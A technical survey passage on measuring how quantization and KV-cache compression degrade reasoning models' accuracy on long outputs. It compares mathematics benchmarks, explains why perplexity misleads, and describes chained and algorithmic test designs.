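### Reasoning models on harder mathematics

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests models that do write long outputs. They include six models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The researchers compressed the weights alone or the cache alone to 4 or 3 bits, or the weights, activations and cache together to 8 or 4 bits.

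The mathematics tests were GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME-120, which consists of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. GPQA-Diamond covered science and LiveCodeBench covered programming. All five tests capped output at 32,768 tokens.

Compressing everything to 8 bits cost less than one point on average with the best method for each model. A 4-bit cache was also close to lossless on the larger models. Below that, losses grew, and they grew fastest on the hardest problems. Liu, Sun and colleagues report up to four times as much degradation on AIME-120 as on GSM8K. These are the scores in percent, before and after compression, for four of the models with a 3-bit cache, using a simplified version of a method called KVQuant:

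| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 88.8 → 86.9 | 89.6 → 83.4 | 34.2 → 15.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 94.1 → 94.1 | 96.0 → 94.4 | 59.2 → 53.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.4 → 94.7 | 96.4 → 96.2 | 61.7 → 53.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 96.3 → 95.3 | 96.0 → 96.8 | 73.3 → 56.7 |

On GSM8K alone, all four would pass as nearly lossless. On AIME-120, QwQ-32B lost 20 of the 88 problems it had solved, and the 8B Llama model lost more than half of its correct answers. QuaRot, which uses the same number of bits, lowered each of these two models' AIME-120 scores by less than 7 points. On GSM8K, the methods differ only slightly for the Llama model and essentially not at all for QwQ.

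Smaller differences in this study deserve less trust. The paper illustrates the effect of difficulty with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which lost 4.17 points on AIME-120, 1.40 on MATH-500 and nothing on GSM8K with everything at 4 bits. But 4.17 points is five problems out of 120. QwQ-32B gained five problems when its cache went to 4 bits, and since rounding is unlikely to improve mathematics, a change of this size could be due to chance.

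### Difficulty or length?

Liu, Sun and colleagues attribute the pattern to difficulty, but output length explains their data about as well, because the two rise together. AIME outputs ran to more than 10,000 tokens. On the harder of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, the models wrote more and compression reduced accuracy more. With everything at 4 bits, the 14B model roughly matched its baseline overall but lost over 2 points at level 5.

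Part of the pattern may arise without either explanation, because the tests start from different scores. If compression halves the odds of solving each problem, a model that solves 95% of a test goes from odds of 19 to 1 to odds of 9.5 to 1, or 90.5%, a loss of 4.5 points. A model that solves 60% drops to 42.9%, a loss of 17.1 points, which is nearly four times as large.

Differences in starting scores also explain why the drop can be larger on an easier benchmark. When Liu, Sun and colleagues compressed the weights of R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 3 bits with GPTQ, the model lost 40 points on GSM8K but 19 on AIME-120, where it had scored only 34 before compression.

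Length can be put to a rough test with the compounding formula from the previous section. Suppose the compressed cache adds fatal errors at a constant rate per token. The share of the baseline's score that survives then shrinks exponentially with the length of the output. R1-Distill-Llama-8B kept 46% of its score on AIME-120. Muller and colleagues' outputs from Qwen3-4B were 3.2 times as long on AIME 2024 as on MATH-500. If the same ratio holds here, the Llama model should have kept

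0.46^(1/3.2) ≈ 0.79

of its MATH-500 score, which would leave it at about 71%. It scored 83.4%. The other three models in the table also did better on MATH-500 than this calculation predicts from their AIME results, though for the 70B model the difference is small. So AIME problems seem to suffer more than their length alone would explain. The ratio comes from a different model and the calculation ignores variation between problems, so this is only suggestive.

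Output on harder problems might be more fragile at the same length because the model's next-token predictions are more often uncertain, which makes token flips more likely. The model may also be worse at detecting its own errors on these problems.

Evidence from eviction also counts against a simple effect of length. Liu, Tang and colleagues compared two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic with only 10% of the cache left. The instruction-tuned version fell from about 80% to about 50%, while the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed at about 60%. If longer outputs always made compression more harmful, the reasoning version should have done worse, since such models usually write much more. Perhaps it repeats important results often enough to withstand the loss of some entries, or corrects more of its errors. The two versions differ in training as well as in output length, so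 the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

### What a clean test of length would need

A clean test would vary only the number of steps. The steps would be equally hard however many there were, as in the running-sum task described earlier, and the prompt length and answer format would stay fixed. The evaluator would apply the same compression to prefill and decoding throughout, and keep any full-precision window much shorter than the shortest output.

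The quantity of interest is then a difference between two differences:

extra loss = (baseline − compressed) on long outputs − (baseline − compressed) on short outputs

A positive result would suggest that length hurts the compressed model more than the baseline. A low score on long outputs is not enough to show this, because the baseline also gets worse with length. Both scores have to stay away from 0% and 100%, or the problem with starting points returns. Reporting the change in odds as well as in percentage points would help.

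Existing experiments meet some of these conditions. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 uncompressed models for five facts on each of 600 Wikipedia topics, using the same questions one at a time and then all together in one longer prompt. Most models were more accurate when they answered the questions separately. In the longer answer, accuracy fell from 51% on the first fact to 30% on the fifth. Some of that decline could come from later facts being more obscure, which shuffling the order would control for. A compressed model could take the same test, and any decline beyond that of its uncompressed baseline would be informative even with the facts in a fixed order.

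*Information-Aware KV Cache Compression for Long Reasoning* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the same long-prompt questions with and without a chain of thought, while an eviction method called SnapKV kept 40% of the cache. Accuracy fell by about 3 points either way, from 54.2% to 51.1% with reasoning and from 50.2% to 47.2% without it. However, SnapKV compressed only the cache entries for the prompt and left the model's reasoning intact. The results therefore don't show what happens when the chain of thought itself is compressed.

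### Perplexity

Developers of compression methods often report perplexity, which requires no questions or answers at all. The model reads an existing text, usually from Wikipedia, and the software records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Li and colleagues used word perplexity, which for a text of W words is

perplexity = exp( −(1/W) · Σ ln p(token | all tokens before it) )

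Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

Even on long text, perplexity doesn't measure how one wrong token leads to later mistakes, because the model gets the correct preceding text at every position, whatever it would have written itself. A wrong plus sign, for example, can't lead to a wrong sum. Errors in the cache can still affect later predictions.

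Perplexity is also an average, so a few serious errors hardly change it. Suppose that in a 1,000-word solution, the probability of one token that could decide the answer drops from 0.9 to 0.1, and everything else stays the same. A perplexity of 10 would rise only to 10.02.

Li and colleagues measured perplexity and GSM8K accuracy for the same compressed models. The GSM8K figures below are averages from the conversation-style prompts described earlier.

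| Model and cache | Word perplexity | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 8-bit | 10.60 | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, K4V2 | 12.28 | 42.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | 9.56 | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 8-bit | 6.68 | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 2-bit | 9.56 | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 8-bit | 168.92 | 87.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4-bit | 599.02 | 5.9% |

The 32B model with a 2-bit cache solves almost none of the problems, yet it has the same perplexity as the 7B model with an 8-bit cache, which solves 72% of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a perplexity near 169 at 8 bits, but its GSM8K score equals that of the uncompressed model. Its developers specialized it in mathematics, so it is probably bad at predicting Wikipedia even without compression. A perplexity score therefore means little without the same model's uncompressed perplexity, which Li and colleagues' perplexity table does not include.

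Within one model, perplexity is more useful. Quantising the keys of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 4 bits raised its perplexity sharply, and its GSM8K accuracy collapsed. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* reports that in 33 of 34 comparisons, the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more accuracy on questions answered from memory. But perplexity did not reliably predict the size of the loss. On Qwen3-1.7B, two settings with almost the same perplexity differed by 11 points on TriviaQA.

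Perplexity can even rank models in the wrong order when the task involves numbers. When *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared compressed models on financial tasks, ranking them by perplexity gave the correct order for classification but not for questions with numerical answers. GPTQ had better perplexity than AWQ, another way of compressing weights, but did worse on all the numerical tests. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such cases, showing that a confident model that makes mistakes can get a better perplexity than a hesitant one that is more often right.

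Perplexity is good at identifying models that are completely broken. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines compressed models that people can download from public libraries. The researchers measured the perplexity of five non-functional versions and found it was 27 to 5,700 times that of the original model, while the 4-bit versions stayed within about 5% of the original. But another compressed version, with six times the original perplexity, still solved 76 of 164 programming tasks.

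## Choose among the existing mathematics tests

A test for damage that builds up over a chain of thought needs problems that make the model write a lot and answers that software can grade. Competition mathematics has both, and several problem sets are free to download. But most of these sets have become too easy for the best models, and their replacements are often too hard for the small open models on which researchers usually test compression.

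### The tests available in late 2026

| Test | Problems | Output per problem | Small open models | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | A few sentences from an ordinary model | 89% (R1-Distill-Llama-8B) | Saturated |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 3,857 tokens (Qwen3-4B) | 84–90% (R1-Distill-Llama-8B) | Saturated |
| AIME, one year | 30 | 12,477 tokens (Qwen3-4B, 2024 set) | 63% (Qwen3-8B, 2025 set) | 97% (GPT-5.5, 2026 set) |
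| HMMT February 2026 | 33 | – | – | 97% (GPT-5.5) |
| Apex Shortlist | 48 | – | – | 94% |
| Apex | 12 | – | – | 80% |
| ArXivMath, current editions | 157 | – | – | 90–97% (GPT-6.1 Sol) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 43 | Limit of 1,000,000 tokens | – | 98% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Evaluators have to fill in the dashes for their own model and should check the other figures too. GSM8K and MATH-500 count as saturated because QwQ-32B, an open model from 2025, already scored 96% on both.

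Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard shows how much output length varies on a single test. It covers 96 models on the 2024 and 2025 problems, with eight runs per model on each set. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with 98.1% and about 10,700 tokens per problem. The small open model gpt-oss-20b scores 86.0% but uses 37,300 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason at length, writes 1,290 tokens and scores 16.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 writes 17,740 tokens with thinking mode on and 1,310 with it off. By April 2026, Vals AI had stopped running new models on AIME because the top scores were so close to 100%.

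HMMT, Apex and ArXivMath come from MathArena, an evaluation platform described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026). HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. For Apex, the researchers collected hard competition problems from 2025 and kept the 12 that four leading models failed on every attempt. The Shortlist holds 48 problems that at least one of those models failed at least once. An 8-billion-parameter model would probably score close to zero on Apex.

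ArXivMath turns results from recent research papers into questions with a single final answer. A new edition appears almost every month, and each retires after three months. GPT-6.1 Sol scored between 90.4% and 96.5% on the three current editions, while the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored between 45.7% and 64.9%. Since August 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues have let models run Python and other mathematical software. Someone testing compression may want to switch these tools off, because a model that does its arithmetic with software has fewer chances to make a mistake in its own text. Scores without tools would probably be lower.

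FrontierMath is harder to use because most of its problems are private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, only 12 of the 338 problems are public, so outsiders can't run a compressed model on the rest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives a score of 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part, which matches 40 correct answers on its 41 private problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Such errors also matter when comparing compression methods, since a problem with a wrong reference answer counts against every method and doesn't help the evaluator compare them.

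Some newer tests use problems with no known answers. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 problems that were open as of August 2026. Models have to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The set may be good for measuring the strongest systems, but a small model would almost certainly solve none of the problems, with or without compression.

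### Scores need room to fall

A test can't separate two methods if the baseline scores close to 0% or 100%. Suppose again that compression halves the odds of solving each problem. On a 30-problem set, a baseline at 50% drops to 33%, a loss of five problems. A baseline at 97% drops to 94%, and one at 3% drops to 1.5%. Both are expected losses of less than one problem.

Saturation depends on the model. Dekoninck and colleagues retired AIME and HMMT from their active suite, but they still consider both useful for evaluating smaller models and for measuring the effect of new methods. Qwen3-8B, for example, scores 63% on AIME 2025, which leaves plenty of room for its score to fall.

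A middling average can also be misleading. Each AIME paper has 15 questions of increasing difficulty, so a model at 50% may solve the first half nearly every time and never solve the second half. Damage to the model can't lower its score on problems it already fails, so the test is effectively half as large as it looks. Running the baseline several times and checking each problem's success rate will reveal this.

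Scores on small test sets are also noisy, which is the main drawback of moving from MATH-500 to AIME. On a set of 30 problems, each problem is worth 3.3 points.

### Old problems may be in the training data

The MATH-500 problems have been on the internet for years, and some models seem to have memorized many of them. A common check is to cut off the end of each problem and see whether the model still gets the answer. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved 82.2% of MATH-500 when given the full problems, 24.4% when given only the first 60% of each problem's text, and 13.2% when given the first 40%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it solved 20% with the full text, one problem with 60% of the text, and none with 40%.

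The newer Qwen3 models show the same contrast. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that Qwen3-14B-Base answered 58% of MATH-500 problems correctly with the last fifth of each problem removed, but that the accuracy of Qwen3 models collapsed on AIME 2025 when its problems were shortened in the same way.

These checks somewhat overstate memorization, because a reader can sometimes guess how a problem ends without having seen it. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) therefore separates problems with at most 8 missing words from those with at least 25. It uses AIME 2026 as a clean control, since all seven models in the study came out before that contest. AIME 2025 is less certain to be clean, because it took place before Qwen3's release and versions of several of its problems were online even before the contest.

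Contamination does less harm here than in a ranking of different models, because the baseline and the compressed version have seen the same problems. It could still hide damage from compression, because a model that remembers an answer may give it after a faulty chain of thought, much as the compressed models in the previous section could still answer trivia questions. The risk is greatest on MATH-500 with Qwen models, a very common combination in compression papers. It extends to the 1.5B and 7B versions of R1-Distill-Qwen, which DeepSeek built on Qwen2.5-Math.

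### Long prompts and long essays

Suites such as LongBench and needle-in-a-haystack tests are poor substitutes for long-output benchmarks because nearly all of the tens of thousands of tokens they put in the cache are prompt. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the first generation of long-context benchmarks as filling the context with data and asking the model to process it. This tests whether the model can still find and combine what it has read, but hardly tests whether it can build on its own output.

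Even among reading tests, a good result on one doesn't carry over to another. *KVzap* (2026), an eviction method, could safely compress more on RULER than on LongBench. Its developers added AIME 2025 to cover reasoning. A model that will read long documents in use should also be tested on reading, but separately.

Long-form writing benchmarks such as LongWeave come closer, because the model has to generate thousands of tokens. They can catch a compressed model that starts repeating itself or stops following an instruction halfway through. Their outputs are hard to grade, however, because a report can pass software checks for required sections and facts and still contain bad reasoning. Errors also spread less in an essay than in a calculation, where a wrong sum early on usually ruins the answer.

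These benchmarks need another model to judge anything that constraints and checklists can't capture, and its grades can be far off. Dekoninck and colleagues had several models grade proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad and then reviewed the grades by hand. The reviewers and GPT-5.4 both gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 47.0%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave them 66.1%. An error of 19 points is larger than most of the differences between compression methods that an evaluator would want to detect. Part of the error would cancel out if the same judge graded both methods, unless compression changes the style of the text and the judge reacts to style. Judging a final answer is much easier. When a model only had to compare answers on ArXivMath with the reference, it agreed with the correct label on 99.65% of responses.

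### What compression researchers use

In 2026, researchers working on cache compression mostly use MATH-500 and AIME. *Adaptive Mass-Segmented KV Compression for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) uses GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. *Spend Bytes on Breadth* (2026) uses MATH-500, both AIME sets and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 science questions. *AvoKV-E* (2026) runs each MATH-500 problem once and each AIME 2025 problem 16 times.

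Of the two tests, AIME produces much longer reasoning, so a method that keeps a fixed number of tokens deletes a larger share of the text there. *AvoKV-E* allowed larger caches on AIME for this reason. If a paper gives one compression figure for both tests, readers should check whether that figure refers to a fixed cache size or a fixed ratio.

*iS-KV* (2026), which compresses the cache by approximating it with smaller matrices, illustrates what each test can show. On MATH-500, R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 418 of 500 problems without compression and 413 with the cache at about a quarter of its size. A rival method, OjaKV, compressed much less but solved only 310, and a gap of 103 problems is hard to attribute to chance. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B scored 63.3% uncompressed, 56.7% with *iS-KV* and 40.0% with the eviction method R-KV. The drop from uncompressed to *iS-KV* is just two problems out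 of 30, which may be a real difference, but a set this small can't establish it on its own.

Developers also need problems for tuning their methods, and these can overlap with someone else's test. *Spend Bytes on Breadth* sensibly calibrates its method on the 60 AIME problems from 2022 and 2023 and tests it on later years. But AIME-120, the set used by Liu, Sun and colleagues and described in the previous section, includes those 60 problems, so it would give this method an unfair advantage.

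### The case of *Hold Onto That Thought*

*Hold Onto That Thought*, by Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, is the most systematic attempt to compare eviction methods on reasoning. Two of its eight tests are mathematical (GSM8K and MATH-500), and the others cover reading comprehension, logic and common sense. They used one non-reasoning model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and four reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, with caches of 128, 256, 384 or 512 tokens. For each test, they drew two random samples of 100 questions and let the model write at most 2,048 tokens.

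The methods differ in how they decide what to keep. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. H2O keeps recent tokens and those that have attracted the most attention so far. SnapKV-D keeps the tokens that the latest stretch of text attends to most, and updates its choice every 128 tokens. R-KV combines attention with a measure of redundancy, so that it can delete near-duplicates. These are the scores in percent with a cache of 512 tokens:

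| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | Same model, MATH-500 | R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | Same model, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 88 | 39 | 70 | 46 |
| StreamingLLM | 87 | 35 | 56 | 29 |
| H2O | 83 | 36 | 61 | 36 |
| SnapKV-D | 53 | 20 | 72 | 41 |
| R-KV | 49 | 20 | 17 | 2 |

On GSM8K, the top three methods rank in opposite order for the ordinary model and the reasoning model, although both are 8-billion-parameter Llamas. Someone who tested only the ordinary model would choose StreamingLLM and rule out SnapKV-D, the best method for the reasoning model. Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues conclude that no single method is best for the ordinary model, since the winner changes from test to test. For the reasoning models, they found that SnapKV-D was usually best and H2O second. They suggest that reasoning models keep repeating the question's key terms, which makes those terms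 easy to identify by the attention they receive.

The choice of test also affects how bad a method looks. KNorm selects tokens by the size of their keys. With R1-Distill-Llama-8B and a 512-token cache, it scored 66% on the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA, compared with 75% with the full cache. On MATH-500, it scored 6%, compared with 46% with the full cache.

The study's weak point is its 2,048-token cap on output. The researchers justify it partly by the average output length, which on MATH-500 was between 1,616 and 1,729 tokens with a full cache. But the figures suggest that the cap was already in force when they measured these lengths, in which case the average could not have exceeded it. R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 46% on MATH-500 in this study, 83.6% in *iS-KV* with a limit of 16,000 tokens, and 89.6% in tests by Liu, Sun and colleagues with a limit of 32,768. The setups differ in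 other ways, but most of the gap probably comes from answers that the model had no room to finish. With the low cap, MATH-500 tested whether the model could solve a problem within 2,048 tokens.

The cap on output length also limited what the study could detect. On MATH-500, SnapKV-D scored 42% with a cache of 128 tokens and 41% with 512, so the test didn't distinguish between the two sizes. The cap can also change the ranking. In a separate experiment with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and a cache of 1,024 tokens, Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues gradually raised the cap. Every method improved at first, and then SnapKV-D overtook the others and stayed ahead. For caches larger than that, they recommend StreamingLLM when the cap is low. The finding that the best method depends on the model and the test is therefore well supported, but the exact rankings may not hold for outputs of 10,000 tokens.

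### A rule for choosing

Before testing any compression method, run the uncompressed model on a few candidate tests with a high output cap, and record its accuracy and output length. Then choose as follows:

1. Drop any test on which the baseline scores below about 20% or above about 90%. Between these limits, halving the odds of success costs at least 8 points.
2. Drop any test on which the average output is much shorter than in the intended use, or not many times longer than the stretch of recent tokens that the method leaves uncompressed.
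3. Of the tests that remain, prefer problems published after the model's release, and leave out any that the method's developers used for tuning.
4. If the remaining sets are small, pool them. AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026 together have 93 problems.

The limits in the first step are a rule of thumb, and a large test set can make up for a baseline slightly outside them. GSM8K is still worth running as a quick check, since a method that fails there needs no further testing.

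For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the rule keeps both MATH-500, where the model scores 84–90%, and AIME, where it scores 34% on the problems from 2022 to 2025. Using both gives the evaluator many problems from MATH-500 and long outputs from AIME. QwQ-32B is too good for MATH-500, but AIME is still suitable because the model scored 73% there. Vals AI lists gpt-oss-120b at 92.6% on AIME, so the evaluator would have to try the Apex Shortlist or ArXivMath instead. For gpt-oss-20b, the evaluator needs to check the output cap, because the model's average output on AIME is longer than the 32,768 tokens that most compression papers allow.

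For Llama 3.3 70B and other models that answer briefly, the rule may exclude every existing test. Their answers to MATH-500 and GSM8K are too short, and AIME is too hard and its answers, at 1,290 tokens per problem, are not long either. The evaluator then has to use a program to generate problems that require longer answers.

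## Build problems whose required length can be set

When no existing test makes a model write enough, an evaluator can build one that does. Evaluators usually put many separate questions in one prompt, chain problems so that each needs the answer to the one before, or have the model work through an algorithm step by step in its output. Software can still grade the answers, and the evaluator can roughly control how much the model has to write by changing the number of questions, chained problems or steps.

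Combining problems also helps with tests that have become too easy. QwQ-32B solves 96% of MATH-500. If it had to solve eight such problems in one response, and its accuracy on each stayed at 96%, it would get all eight right only about 72% of the time.

### Many independent questions in one prompt

*LongGenBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) turns short tests such as GSM8K into long ones. Each prompt contains an instruction and eight worked examples, followed by K questions that the model must answer in order in a single response. A program then extracts each answer and compares it with the reference. The process repeats with the next K questions for T rounds in total, so the model answers K × T questions. For GSM8K, K was 30 or 35 and T was 20. In their cost estimate, the researchers put the average response at about 3,600 tokens, under a cap of 4,096.

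In one question, Terry eats 2 yogurts a day and yogurts cost $5 for four, so the model calculates his spending over 30 days as 30 × 2 = 60 yogurts, then 60 / 4 × 5 = $75. In the next, 20% of 25 oranges are unripe, 1 is bad and 2 are sour, so the model calculates the number of good oranges as 25 − 5 − 1 − 2 = 17. The second answer does not depend on the first. In a sample response with 35 answers, numbers 24 and 25 are wrong and number 28 is right.

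These are some of the GSM8K scores, in percent:

| Model | One question at a time | 30 or 35 at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.1 | 75.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.1 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.2 | 85.0 |
| ChatGLM4-9B-Chat | 79.6 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 79.6 | 32.5 |

These models are all old now, but their losses varied widely. Two small models with the same score on single questions lost 11 and 47 points. The single-question scores come from the developers' own reports, so differences in prompts could explain part of the losses. For two models, Liu, Dong and colleagues ran a better control, giving the model the whole list but asking it to answer only one question. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 74.3% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 86.1%, about the same as in the first column. Reading a long list barely lowered the scores, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's loss came from writing the long response.

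Accuracy also fell from the first question in a response to the last, but the researchers had sorted the questions from shortest to longest, and longer questions are probably harder. The drop may therefore reflect difficulty as well as output length. Someone testing compression should rotate the order so that each question comes early in some prompts and late in others. They can then compare accuracy on the same questions in both positions, with and without compression, to measure how much extra accuracy is lost to compression later in the output.

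The main limitation is that the model hardly needs its own earlier text. A wrong answer may make later ones a little less reliable, as in the running-sum experiments of Sinha and colleagues, but it doesn't make them wrong. A KV cache eviction method could delete every finished answer with almost no drop in the score. The test measures whether a model stays accurate and orderly over many short tasks, so a good score is weak evidence that it can sustain a single long argument.

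Later researchers applied the same method to reasoning models. REST, a 2025 test, puts several unrelated questions in one prompt, and *R-Horizon* (2025) reports that reasoning models are less accurate than usual on it. *R-Horizon* makes its mathematics problems depend on each other, but it combines programming problems the way REST does, because a program is hard to use as input to the next question.

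### Problems that need the previous answer

The simplest chain has two questions. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) pairs GSM8K questions and replaces a number in the second with X, the answer to the first. If a model separately solves a share S₁ of the first questions and S₂ of the second, it should solve S₁ × S₂ of the pairs, and any shortfall is due to combining them.

*R-Horizon* extends this to longer chains of competition problems. Its program keeps problems that have a whole-number answer and contain at least one whole number, and a language model checks which numbers the problem can't be solved without. Suppose the first problem has the answer a, and the second contains such a number m. The program replaces m with a variable and adds the line

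variable = (answer to the previous problem) + (m − a)

A correct answer therefore restores the original number. Of the 500 problems in MATH-500, 257 were suitable, as were 28 of the 30 in each AIME set.

One of the paper's examples starts with a game in which Alice and Bob take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a stack. The model has to count the stack sizes up to 2,024 for which Bob can force a win, and the answer is 809. In the second problem, Aya walks 9 kilometers and stops for coffee. At her usual speed, the walk and the stop together take "the previous answer minus 805" hours, which is 4. If she walks 2 km/h faster, they take 2 hours and 24 minutes. The model has to find how long they take if she walks 0.5 km/h faster than usual.

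With 4 hours, the usual speed is 2.5 km/h, the coffee stop lasts 24 minutes and the answer is 204 minutes. A third problem then uses 204 − 150 = 54 as the surface area of a box, and a fourth uses the third's answer. If the model miscounts the game by one and gets 808, the walk takes 3 hours instead of 4, and correct algebra carries the error into an answer of about 168.3 minutes. Because AIME answers are whole numbers, the model may recognize that something is wrong and go back to check.

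A response counts as correct only if every answer in it is right. The prediction is the product of the pass rates of the separate problems:

expected accuracy = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The predictions in the table below are approximate because they assume that every problem has the model's average pass rate on that test. All scores are percentages.

| Model and test | Alone | Problems in chain | Predicted | Observed |
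|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 93.6 | 8 | 59 | 11.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 93.6 | 16 | 35 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 48.3 | 2 | 23 | 16.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3 | 5 | 51 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7 | 5 | 72 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3 | 5 | 67 | 29.2 |

Most but not all results are far below the prediction. The large Qwen3 model solves the 2024 and 2025 problems about equally well when given one at a time, yet it nearly matches the prediction on the 2024 set and falls 38 points below it on the 2025 set. The 2025 solutions may be longer, or the model may partly remember the 2024 ones. Either way, the shortfall on one set of problems doesn't predict the shortfall on another.

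Dependence between the problems explains only part of the shortfall. When *R-Horizon* joined MATH-500 problems without linking them, the 7B model still did worse than the product predicts, though clearly better than on linked chains. Most errors were ordinary mistakes within a problem, and few came from computing the linking variable. Models also often stopped before answering every problem, and they spent too many tokens on the early ones. In more than half of the cases, they never looked back beyond the current problem.

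The product rule assumes that each problem is as easy inside the chain as it is alone and that success on one is independent of success on another, as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) explains. The rule also fails if the evaluator gives the model several attempts and counts any success. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving each of two problems on a single attempt, and gets two attempts. Tested separately, it solves each problem at least once with probability 0.75, so the rule predicts 0.5625 for the chain. But in the chain, a single attempt has to solve both problems, and the probability that at least one of the two attempts does so is 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375. The result is 12.5 points below the prediction even though chaining did not make either problem harder. Predictions should therefore use single-attempt pass rates.

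In a test of compression, the size of the gap between predicted and observed accuracy matters less than whether compression widens it. To check this, testers can compare the baseline and compressed models' observed accuracy on identical chains, alongside their pass rates on the single problems. If compression lowers accuracy by 1 point per problem and by 20 points on a chain of eight, the product rule doesn't explain the whole drop, since going from 96% to 95% per problem would lower accuracy on the chain only from 72% to 66%.

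### Algorithms carried out by hand

A program can also generate a task from scratch, with as many steps as the evaluator wants. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) does this with questions that apply an update rule N times to a starting value, and makes 30 versions of each question. *LongReasonArena* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2025) instead takes programming exercises from the website LeetCode and asks models to work out what the solution program would return for a given input, without running it.

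Two Sum is one of the simplest. The model gets a list of numbers and a target, and has to find the positions of two numbers that add up to the target. Take the list 4, 9, 1, 6 and the target 7, and count positions from 0:

| Position | Number | Needed partner | Seen earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | No |
| 1 | 9 | −2 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | No |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | Yes, at position 2 |

The answer is positions 2 and 3. A list twice as long takes up to twice as many steps, and each step needs only a subtraction and a search through the earlier numbers.

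To build the collection, Ding and colleagues had GPT-5 write a program for each exercise that generates random inputs. They kept a program only if it produced ten valid inputs in a row and those inputs covered more than 90% of the solution's code. They ran the solution on each input to get the reference answer and counted the lines executed to estimate the number of steps. (Three lines inside a loop that runs ten times count as 30.) They assume that a model needs at least 10 tokens per executed line.

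The three levels cover 100 to 10,000 lines, 10,000 to 100,000, and 100,000 to a million. The prompts stay short, with a median of 2,702 tokens even at Level 3. These are the scores in percent for three models:

| Level | Median lines executed | Minimum tokens, by the estimate | GPT-5 | QwQ-32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,197 | 1,000 | 84.2 | 56.2 | 22.7 |
| 2 | 30,683 | 100,000 | 48.3 | 20.6 | 8.7 |
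| 3 | 183,628 | 1,000,000 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 5.9 |

Accuracy falls almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. For GPT-5, a linear fit explains 96% of the variation. Judging by the medians in the table, GPT-5's accuracy drops about 26 points each time the number of steps grows tenfold. This trend can't continue forever, since accuracy would reach zero at about 2 million lines.

This decline is much slower than the compounding formula p^t predicts. The median at Level 2 is about 26 times the median at Level 1, so if every step carried the same risk, GPT-5 would drop from 84% to about 1%. It drops to 48%. One likely reason is that the test mixes hundreds of exercises. A model may almost never make a mistake on some and fail on others right away, and an average over such a mixture falls more slowly than p^t. The other likely reason is that models don't execute every step.

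The open models' scores at Level 3 are strong evidence that they skip steps. Ding and colleagues let open reasoning models such as QwQ-32B write at most about 32,000 tokens, a thirtieth of the estimated length that Level 3 requires. QwQ-32B still got 13.4% right, so it must have found shorter routes or guessed. A Level 3 score from a model with this cap therefore doesn't show that it can reason for a million tokens. For a compression test with the same cap, the evaluator should generate inputs of at most about 3,000 lines and check how much the model actually writes.

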